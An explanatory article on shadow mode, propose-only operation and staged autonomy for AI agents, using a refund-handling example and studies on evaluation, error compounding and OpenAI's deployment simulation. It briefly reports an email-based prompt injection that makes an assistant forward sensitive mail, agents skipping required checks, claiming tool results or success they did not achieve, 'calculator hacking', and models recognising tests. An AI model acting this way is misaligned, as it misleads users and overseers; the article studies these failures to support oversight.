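# Shadow Mode and Staged Autonomy as Evidence for Trusting AI Agents

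## What are shadow mode, propose-only operation and staged autonomy?

Shadow mode, propose-only operation and staged autonomy are ways of restricting an AI agent while its operator finds out how well it works. In shadow mode, the agent receives real inputs and records what it would do, but its decisions don't take effect. In propose-only operation, the agent drafts each action, and a person must approve the draft before it takes effect. In staged autonomy, the operator lets the agent act without prior approval, at first within a limited scope, which the operator widens in steps as evidence accumulates. Operators usually use the three in this order because they want to start by observing the agent where it cannot hurt anyone.

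A retailer that receives 10,000 refund requests a month, all now decided by staff, might want an agent to take over some or all of the work. For each request, the agent would read the customer's message, look up the order and delivery record, compare them with the refund policy, and then pay, refuse, ask for more information or pass the case to a person. Most of the requests are routine, such as a shirt in the wrong size or a parcel that never arrived. Some involve expensive goods, and a few come from people who have learned what to write to get money back.

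### Ability, reach and permission

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses a language model that directs its own process and tool use. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent more broadly, as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. This definition is sufficient for the refund case. An agent's tools are the software functions it uses to act, such as a database search or a payment command.

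People tend to conflate three questions about such an agent. The first is whether the refund agent can tell a genuine claim from a false one and work out the right sum, which depends on its ability. The second is whether it could send 900 dollars to a customer's card if it tried, which depends on its tools and their credentials. The third is whether it may send the 900 dollars without asking anyone, which is the retailer's decision and isn't determined by any fact about the model.

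*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this distinction to ordinary employment, where a person fully able to do a task may still need approval first or have authority over only a small part of it. The paper's framework, written at ExxonMobil, therefore rates each agent on five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. The capability rating sets the highest autonomy level an agent may be given, but the agent's actual level can be lower. An agent's reach also varies separately. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may run in the background all day unwatched, while an agent with many tools may often stop to ask for its user's view.

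Official guidance can be looser about this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January 2026 and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), updated it in May. The first version separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy, but the action-space covers both the tools an agent has and the actions it may take with them. These match only if someone has limited the tools to what the permitted actions require.

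OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security nonprofit's list of risks, describes an assistant that summarises incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing malicious instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive material and forwards it. A plugin without a send function would have prevented this, as would a login with read-only scope or a rule that the user must personally press "send" on every draft. Only the last of these restricts the assistant's autonomy rather than its functions or permissions.

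In shadow mode, the refund agent should have no working payment command. If the command works and the agent has only been instructed not to use it, the retailer is relying on the same behaviour it set out to examine.

### From watching to acting

Published sequences vary in the names and number of their stages. The table below applies a typical sequence to the refund requests.

| Stage | Who decides | What takes effect | Evidence the stage produces |
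|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Staff | Staff decisions; the agent reads requests and records but chooses nothing | Gaps in the data, broken connections, the mix of requests |
| Shadow mode | Staff | Staff decisions; the agent's choices go into a log | The agent's choice and the staff's choice on the same request |
| Propose-only operation | The employee who reviews the draft | Drafts that the employee approves | Approvals, edits and rejections, and the results of approved drafts |
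| Act with sampled review | The agent, within its grant | The agent's actions, at once | Reviewers' verdicts on a sample, and customers' responses |
| Act with later audit | The agent, usually within a wider grant | The agent's actions, at once | Periodic audits, complaints and disputed payments |

During the shadow stage, staff still make the real decisions while the agent runs in shadow. The person or system in this role is called the incumbent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes the stage as running the agent on real inputs with all side effects blocked, including external writes. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. According to the guide, running an agent beside the existing process exposes missing data, fragile integrations and correction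 work that employees had been doing unnoticed. Managers probably expect the correction work least.

The simplest figure from a shadow run is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the agent's choice matches the incumbent's. But if the agent refuses a false claim that an employee paid, the disagreement lowers its score even though it was right. The adjudicated error rate avoids this problem by measuring the share of the agent's choices that independent reviewers judge wrong, whatever the incumbent did. Severe errors, whose harm is large or irreversible, need a separate count, because a single payment of 5,000 dollars to a fraudster would barely change an average over 10,000 requests.

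Propose-only operation is the first stage in which something the agent wrote reaches a customer, and a person must approve it before it does. From the fourth stage on, the agent holds a staged autonomy grant. The retailer would normally issue this grant by action class, a group of actions with similar consequences, such as refunds under 50 dollars. IMDA suggests other ways to keep a first rollout small, which are to start with trained or experienced users, more secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "graduated authority" when low-trust agents work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention.

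A gate is the written condition an agent must meet before it moves to a stage with more freedom. Demotion is the agent's return to a stage with less freedom. An effect ceiling is a limit on what an agent may do that stays the same however well the agent performs, such as a rule that a person must sign every refund above 1,000 dollars.

### Two published ladders

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

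*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), a proposal for how companies should organise the information their agents work from, uses four levels of trust. At "shadow" the agent drafts an action and never executes it. At "assist" a human approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent executes and a human checks a sample of the results. At "full" the agent executes freely and its actions are audited afterwards. These levels match the last four rows of the table almost exactly.

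The two ladders do not line up neatly. The fourth level of Feng and colleagues differs from propose-only operation, despite the name "approver", because the approver sees only a handful of exceptions. Their first level is closer, since the agent may suggest an action but waits for the user's approval before executing it. Shadow mode has no obvious place on their ladder, because an agent in shadow mode does not yet serve a user. Sampled review also differs from the approver's role in a way that matters for evidence, because the human picks which cases to inspect, whereas the approver depends largely on the agent to recognise that a case deserves attention.

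They also differ in what they assign autonomy to. Feng and colleagues describe how a user and an agent work together, while Larsen and Moghaddam assign trust to individual skills. One sales agent may therefore qualify leads at "full" and negotiate contracts at "shadow" on the same call. Larsen and Moghaddam also require human approval for sensitive actions, such as refunds above a threshold, regardless of trust elsewhere. This requirement works as an effect ceiling. Their division is more useful for the refund agent because nobody needs to decide whether to trust the agent in general.

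Neither ladder specifies what would justify a move from one level to the next. Feng and colleagues intend theirs to be "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They propose finding an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs, but someone still has to choose the tasks and the threshold. In Larsen and Moghaddam's ladder, only a human may raise an agent's level, while an automatic controller may lower it after a severe regression. They write that how outcomes should otherwise change the level "is open".

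Other frameworks have the same gap. Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no explicit decision procedure, yet the key step in their own flowchart is deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which they leave to the company's existing risk assessment. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) requires "demonstrated reliability" at each step of its four-stage sequence but doesn't specify how much. *CAGE-1* (2026) is more demanding and requires a formal evaluation and evidence review before high-risk deployments at its upper two levels.

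An agent's level describes how freely it runs but not whether anyone tested it at lower levels first, and this omission matters for products already on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. It found that people using business platforms design an agent at the first or second level, with the AI assisting them. Once deployed, the agent often runs between the third and fifth levels, triggered by a new email or a database change, with no human involved in the task.

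### Older versions of the same idea

Engineers graded levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a similar scale. Shadow mode descends from parallel running. A company replacing its payroll software, for example, would run the old and new systems side by side for a while, pay people from the old one and compare the totals. Hospitals do much the same in silent trials, in which a predictive model scores real patients but the clinicians treating them don't see the scores. Tesla brought the phrase "shadow mode" to a wide audience in October 2016, when it announced that its new self-driving system would first run that way.

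Canary releases differ from shadow mode because developers send a small share of real users to a new version of their software and watch for trouble before they send the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls shadow mode passive and live comparisons active, and recommends using the passive kind first for most safety-critical network systems.

### What a restricted agent never meets

The difference between passive and active matters because an action changes what happens next. Suppose a customer reports that a parcel never arrived. The agent in shadow mode would refuse the claim, but an employee pays it. The log records one disagreement, and nobody learns how the customer would have responded to a refusal. They might have sent a photograph of the empty doorstep, disputed the charge with their bank, or found the parcel at a neighbour's. Nobody learns how the agent would have handled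 that response either. This is called an open-loop test because the agent's choices do not affect what it sees next.

Once the agent's refusals reach customers, the customers reply, and a mistake in its first answer becomes part of the situation it must respond to next. This is a closed-loop test, meaning that the agent's choices change the situations it later faces. Propose-only operation closes the loop only for the drafts that a person approves. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in online services, where an action changes both the system and the evidence for later decisions. In its example, restarting a payment service with a memory fault may lower response times for a while without fixing the fault, so the system looks healthier than it is to whoever checks it next.

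Evidence can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the agent. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which the operator gathered evidence and those in which the agent will act. If the retailer runs its shadow test in March and goes live in December, the agent will have to handle gift returns from people who are not named on the order. The agent's own behavior can also cause a shift, through a closed loop. If it pays every claim under $50 without asking questions, some customers will learn to claim $49. The March log will contain few such claims because staff were questioning customers then.

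Zhao and colleagues apply this caution when they grade evidence. They give a shadow workflow the same grade as a user study, because both show that people use a system but not that it improves outcomes. They reserve the top grade for canaries and controlled comparisons in production. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 only advise and six investigate with read-only access. The other two can make changes, and neither has top-grade evidence.

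People still extend trust to agents, often informally. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at Zup, a software company, start in a mode where they confirm every file edit and shell command, and switch to a mode with minimal interruption as their confidence grows. They gain that confidence by watching the agent while a human can still stop each step, and they infer that an agent that did well under restriction will do well with more freedom. The refund retailer would make the same inference if it connected the payment command because the agent had a good month in shadow mode.

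## How does a shadow run work, and what can it measure?

A shadow run is fairly simple for software that only writes text, because the operator only has to record the output. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) suggests a shadow run for high-risk language-model features in clinical software. An agent that moves money and edits records needs more engineering, and flaws in that engineering cause errors in the results.

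### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that a 60-dollar kettle never arrived. When the message reaches the staff queue, the retailer's software copies it to the agent. If the agent looks up the order an hour later, after an employee has paid the refund, the record already shows the refund. So the agent has to either run before the staff do or see the order, delivery and payment records as they stood when the message came in.

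The agent then finds the order, opens the courier's record and checks the refund policy. It can do these lookups on the live systems through a read-only login, although engineers should check for any that leave a trace, such as marking a message as opened.

When the agent tries to act, software between it and its tools intercepts the call. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading information, writing to a database and communicating with the user. The software has to intercept the email to the customer as well as the payment, since an email promising 60 dollars commits the retailer almost as firmly as sending the money. It logs the proposed action in full, including the amount, the card and the wording of the message, along with every earlier lookup.

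Meanwhile an employee decides the same request. Software pairs the two decisions and marks whether they match, using a rule that the retailer should fix in advance. For example, the rule should settle whether a refund of 54 dollars, with postage deducted, counts as the same decision as a refund of 60. Reviewers then adjudicate, meaning they look at the evidence and judge which decisions were right.

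The employee must not see the agent's choice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual doctor's visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because they could see the list, we can't tell from this figure how often they would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

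### The reply to a blocked write

Shadow mode intercepts the refund agent's payment command, so no payment happens and no real reply comes back. The agent needs that reply because its next step depends on whether it receives a confirmation number or an error about an expired card. A simpler model that scores an X-ray doesn't have this problem because it is finished once it has produced the score.

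The simplest option is to stop the run at the first blocked write. Everything in the log is then genuine, and that may be enough for the kettle, where the main decision was whether to pay. But the retailer doesn't see what the agent would have done next, including what it would have told the customer and how it would have handled a failed payment. For an agent whose tasks involve a dozen writes, the log would cover only the start of each task.

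A sandbox copy lets the agent continue its task. Engineers duplicate the order database and payment software, and the agent writes to the duplicate. If it makes a payment and then checks the order again, it finds the payment recorded. If an interceptor had kept the payment from reaching a live database, the agent would find the order still unpaid and might pay a second time, an error caused by the test. Engineers have to build the copy, keep it current, and guard a second set of customer data. They can't copy some systems, such as the customer's bank.

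The remaining option is to simulate the reply with ordinary code or another language model. This is easy to start but also easy to get wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real servers they imitated. A baseline simulator returned generic error templates where the real servers returned specific codes and formats. A more careful simulator, built in code, roughly tripled two measures of textual similarity to the real replies. A fair comparison also required rebuilding the starting state of each recorded task, because a simulator can fail just by lacking a user record that the real server had. *EnvSimBench* (2026) evaluates the simulator rather than the agent.

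Simulated users are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language-model simulators on a customer-service benchmark. The simulators created what the paper calls an "easy mode", which inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback while real users expressed dissatisfaction. If a retailer uses a model to simulate customers who have been refused a refund, those simulated customers will probably argue less than real ones would.

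It seems best to stop the refund agent's first shadow run at the payment. The retailer can add a sandbox for the later steps once the agent's basic decisions look sound.

### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose the agent and the staff make the same decision on 9,500 of a month's 10,000 requests. A manager might conclude from the 95% agreement rate that the agent is wrong about 5% of the time. Now suppose reviewers determine the correct decision for every request.

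| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and staff agree | 9,100 | 400 | 9,500 |
| Agent and staff disagree | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The 400 shared errors come from a staff habit of paying small claims for missing parcels without opening the courier's delivery photo. The agent does the same because its instructions include past staff decisions as examples. The agent was right in 300 disagreements, all over late returns that employees refused because they had overlooked a holiday extension in the policy. The staff were right in the other 200.

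The agent's adjudicated error rate is therefore 6%, and the staff's is 7%. If the reviewers had looked only at disagreements to save time, they would have found 200 agent errors and reported an error rate of 2%. They also need to review a random sample of the agreements to find errors that the agent and staff share. A sample of 500 agreements would contain about 21 such errors.

Shared errors on this scale are realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, one group of physicians worked without help while the AI generated suggestions they never saw, in effect a shadow run. The AI was wrong in 47 of this group's 120 consultations, and in 19 of those 47 the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

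Agreement alone doesn't show which side is better. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, examines 5,105 yes-or-no judgements by GPT-4.1 and pairs of clinicians, in which all three agreed 66.2% of the time. These data fit one possible set of true answers that makes the clinicians 87.6% accurate and the model 66.2%, but they also fit another that makes the model 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%.

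Overall agreement rates are least informative about rare, serious cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives a constructed example in which an AI judge checks whether clinical notes kept an emergency instruction. The judge agrees with clinicians on 90% of notes in two different sets and misses five unsafe notes in each. It still catches 90% of the unsafe notes in the set where they are common, but none in the set where those five are the only ones. Fraudulent refund claims are also rare, so the same problem can arise with them.

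### Who decides what was right

Adjudication needs a standard, and the standard is often another staff decision. In *The silent trial*, which tested a model for kidney obstruction, researchers counted a patient as having the condition if the patient had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences.

Experts also disagree with one another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists using the same guidelines and transcripts reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The paper recommends hiding the judge's score and the other reviewers' ratings from each reviewer, and setting the rules for resolving disagreements before the review starts. For refunds, reviewers should also not know which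 decision came from the agent.

Sometimes an agent and a person disagree because the person has information the agent never received, and neither is at fault. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes specialists who overruled an AI's recommendation because of the patient's other illnesses, earlier side effects or wishes, which weren't in the data the AI received. If a customer explained the missing kettle by phone and nobody typed up the call, the agent may decide wrongly for the same reason. The retailer should still count the error, but a better model won't fix it.

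Human review is slow, and companies already use models for part of it. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a model as judge. In the paper's case studies, the teams that used model judges sent experts the low-confidence cases and a sample of the high-confidence ones.

That sampling is necessary because model judges miss many errors. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, inserted one wrong but validly formatted value into an agent's first tool call. A rule-based check of the calls, the resulting data and the answer found that the error rate rose by 22 percentage points, while a panel of model judges found a rise of 2.5 points on the same pairs of runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges systematically fail to spot "false success", where an agent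 reports that a task is done when it isn't.

### Right answers without the required steps

Even careful adjudication can miss a skipped step if reviewers look only at the final decision. Suppose the policy requires the agent to check the courier's record before refunding a missing parcel. Most missing-parcel claims are honest, so an agent that never checks will usually pay the right people. Its accuracy will stay high until dishonest claims become more common.

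Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how often four models reached correct answers without following the prescribed steps in 15,475 trials of simulated business procedures. Across all the tasks, such answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. In an extreme case, a task that involved verifying business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came without the prescribed verification. When a server released the procedure one step at a time, the share across all tasks fell to 0.2% to 0.3% of trials, partly because the server withheld each step until the model reported the previous one complete. Raw accuracy also fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points for the three more capable models.

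Cao and colleagues found a much larger problem on a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, which includes returns and refunds. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained a violation. The researchers defined violations broadly, counting misstating a policy to the customer as well as breaking one, and GPT-5 did most of the judging. They also found faults in the benchmark when they examined 131 cases by hand. The 78% is therefore not an estimate of the share of refunds paid without a required check.

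Skipped steps can be rarer and more regular in payments. Huang, Chua and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, ran 18 models through 90,000 payment tasks and found that 10 of them sometimes skipped the step in which the user confirms the purchase. They did so when the request used a direct phrase such as "Process my payment". GPT-4.1 completed every payment task, but the published scores imply that it skipped the confirmation in four or five of 1,250 runs. A reviewer who sampled finished payments would almost certainly have missed those skips.

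If a shadow log includes the order of the agent's calls, a simple rule can catch such cases by checking whether a courier lookup came before each proposed payment. The rule must use the calls that actually ran, because Gurram found that agents reported tool results without any call in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the test software accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output.

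### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Most shadow runs end without anyone checking whether they predicted the agent's later behaviour. OpenAI has made that check for chat models. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) introduced the method, and the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), gives the full account.

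The method replays recorded conversations instead of copying live ones. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The earlier part, called the prefix, stays fixed. Automated graders then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known kinds, such as lying about tool results or producing hateful content. Researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, then measure the real rate with the same graders. Because the graders judge each reply on its own merits, the result resembles an adjudicated error rate and doesn't depend on agreement with the old model.

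The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models, and conversations with attachments.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues therefore describe the final forecasts as made without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before deployment. For earlier releases, the team made its forecasts retrospectively.

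In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's existing test of deliberately difficult prompts. These cases include only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only four of them involve GPT-5.4. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

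The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. It did better where rates changed a lot, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 categories, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

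The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The old rate was 11 in 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2. According to the paper, an audit of simulated conversations would have discovered the behaviour before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The same method still badly misjudged how common the behaviour would be three releases into the series.

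To find the cause of such misses, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap had to come from the test set-up. Set-up differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. Once its agent is live, a retailer could run the same test by rerunning real cases through the shadow system and checking whether the decisions match those the agent made live.

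### Could the model tell?

Tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, a problem known as evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 rarely recognised replayed conversations as tests. When asked to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations.

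The pattern was similar in the model's written reasoning, where it considered the oversight process in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of conventional alignment tests. These results strongly support using real inputs. They apply less directly to an agent in shadow mode, which may receive real inputs but not real tool replies.

OpenAI says the method can measure behaviour that occurs in as few as about 1 in 200,000 messages, and rarer behaviour needs other tests. A retailer that shadows 10,000 requests a month will catch far fewer rare behaviours. The simulation also covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users respond and any errors that build up over a long task. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those experiments used chats rather than long tasks.

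### Coding agents and outside evaluators

OpenAI also tried the method on coding agents, where blocked writes are a constant problem. It took about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4 and had the unreleased GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. GPT-5.5 could have caused the harm the test was meant to predict if it had acted on live systems, so another model generated the tool responses.

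That model had four aids: the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services. The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated run and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, which is about what guessing would give.

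This makes simulated replies look much more promising than they did in the smaller studies. Still, the team tuned the simulator against the judge over eight rounds, and a run that looks real to a model could still mislead an agent. The record of the original run is also less useful when the new agent takes a different path, which is when a shadow run is most informative. Few retailers have an archive of past tool calls like OpenAI's.

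Outsiders usually don't even have the conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. They replayed about 100,000 of these with recent models. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own recent data.

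This is useful, if rough, for a buyer or regulator, but it works much less well for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected with agent work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Short chats from 2023 contain little agent work to replay.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Silent trials are the hospital version of shadow mode. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that these trials can test data security, feasibility and fit with the workflow as well as accuracy, and can help staff choose the score at which a patient counts as high-risk.

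In practice, most trials have been narrower. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) searched for work published between 2015 and 2025, identified 891 articles and included 75. The overwhelming majority reported technical measures, such as how well a model's scores separated patients with a condition from those without it. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against patients' actual clinical condition, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The articles also contained relatively little about how people would use the tools or about involving staff and others affected.

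No formal guidelines exist for these trials. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful". The review is part of Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

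McCradden and colleagues also say that silent trials could examine local fairness and patient engagement but usually don't. Fairness is a concern for the refund agent too. With an overall error rate of 6%, it could still have a much higher rate for customers who write in a second language, or who live in apartment blocks where couriers often record deliveries to the wrong door. The retailer can check this from its existing shadow log if reviewers adjudicate enough cases from each group.

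## Why can an agent that did well in shadow fail when it acts?

In shadow mode the incumbent's decisions take effect, so they also determine what the agent sees next. This hardly matters for a request that takes one decision. But suppose a customer says that a camera never arrived, and the dispute runs over six messages. The agent drafts a reply to each message, but the customer receives an employee's reply instead. In the second round the employee asks for a photo of the building's entrance. By the third round the agent has the photo too and correctly recommends a refund, but it might never have asked for the photo if it had been handling the dispute itself.

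Each of the six decisions in the log of this dispute starts from a situation that a competent employee created. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments in which developers train and test agents, describes offline testing similarly. The tester compares a single predicted action with an expert's action, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own choices. Once the agent acts, it has to work from situations it created, some of them through its own mistakes.

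### How errors compound

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from records of what the expert did. The program then has to act alone, so imitation learning researchers met this problem early. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the program's total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the share of steps at which the program's choice differs from the expert's, measured in situations the expert produced. In shadow mode, ε is one minus the per-step agreement rate. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the program's total penalty when working alone is on average at most T²ε higher than the expert's. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that some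 tasks reach this bound.

For a 50-step task and a 1% error rate, the bound is at most 25 wrong steps per task. If errors were independent and each spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.5 wrong steps per task, and 39% of tasks would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for where the extra errors come from. The program makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it gets that step and every later one wrong, a total of T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying each total by its probability and adding up the results over the 50 steps gives an average of 10.9 wrong steps per task. The share of tasks with an error is still 39%, but those tasks now average about 28 wrong steps each.

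The errors have to come early to reach the full 25. An average of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% error rate at the first step and none at the other 49. If the program never recovers from an error at the first step, it fails half of all tasks from the start.

| Assumption (50 steps, 1% average error rate) | Tasks with an error | Wrong steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and affect only their own step | 39% | 0.5 |
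| Errors are equally likely at every step, and the agent is lost after the first | 39% | 10.9 |
| All errors come at the first step, and the agent is lost after it | 50% | 25 |

A shadow report with a single error rate for all steps fits every row of this table.

Real agents recover from some of their mistakes. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) examined 20,000 forks of coding-agent runs. In each fork, the agent took a different action at one point and then carried on. About 12% of the substitute actions were immediately invalid, but the final score in those forks was on average only 0.15 lower than in the original runs. According to the paper, later actions can repair the damage.

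Still, the error rate itself can rise once a system leaves the expert's path. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of turns for self-driving models, measured this for a model called garage. When the model was placed at positions from recorded human drives, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2% to 3% of frames inside junctions, which is the rate a shadow run would have reported. When it drove on from its own positions, the rate was 12%.

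### Letting the agent make its own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell propose a remedy, an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from records of the expert's actions. It then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The program learns from the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The method requires an expert who stays available and a setting where the program's mistakes are acceptable.

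With ε now measured in the program's own situations, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything after it. For 50 steps, a 1% error rate and a u of 2, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 25 under the earlier bound. But if a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound 25 again. If an agent asks a customer for the wrong document, u is small because the next message can correct the mistake, but a payment to a fraudster's card usually can't be corrected.

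Even if the retailer doesn't plan to train anything, it can use the theorem to decide what to measure. An error rate from situations the agent reached through its own actions supports a much stronger conclusion than the same rate from situations the staff reached. The retailer can produce some situations of the first kind by running the agent in a sandbox copy of the order system, although the customer there is still simulated.

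Gao and colleagues show one example of how much the extra interaction can help. They started with an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and a DAgger stage in the simulator then raised it to 76%. When they left out the examples from the model's own positions, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 percentage points across three simulators, so those examples explain part of the improvement.

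Later theory is more favorable to learning from logs alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that a program can learn offline with total error that grows only linearly with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the program uses one rule for all steps and is trained with the logarithmic loss, and that some setting of the program could copy the expert exactly. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

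This is good news for people who train imitators, but it helps the retailer less. A shadow run measures a program's share of wrong actions, and Foster and colleagues confirm that the quadratic bound is still tight in general when that share is all we know about the program.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A shadow run has another gap, even for tasks with a single decision. When the incumbent chose differently from the agent, the log doesn't show the result of the agent's choice, as with the refused claim for a missing parcel. The two probably agree more often on easy requests, so the outcomes the retailer can attribute to the agent's choices come mostly from those requests.

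*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) ran into this problem when testing a policy that sets how many tokens and tools an agent may use on each task. Because the policy ran only in shadow, the paper concludes that the logs cannot show how much it would have saved. An offline replay estimated savings of 47.2%, but that figure depended on a model of how usage would respond. The replay was more useful for revealing that the policy gave too small a budget to 64.1% of the coding tasks that needed tools. A repair reduced that share to 1.0% and the estimated savings to 34.9%. This fault could be found without observing outcomes because the records showed clearly enough what the coding tasks needed.

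Adjudication helps the refund retailer in a similar way. Reviewers can tell from the file whether a refusal would have followed the policy, but not whether the customer would have disputed the charge.

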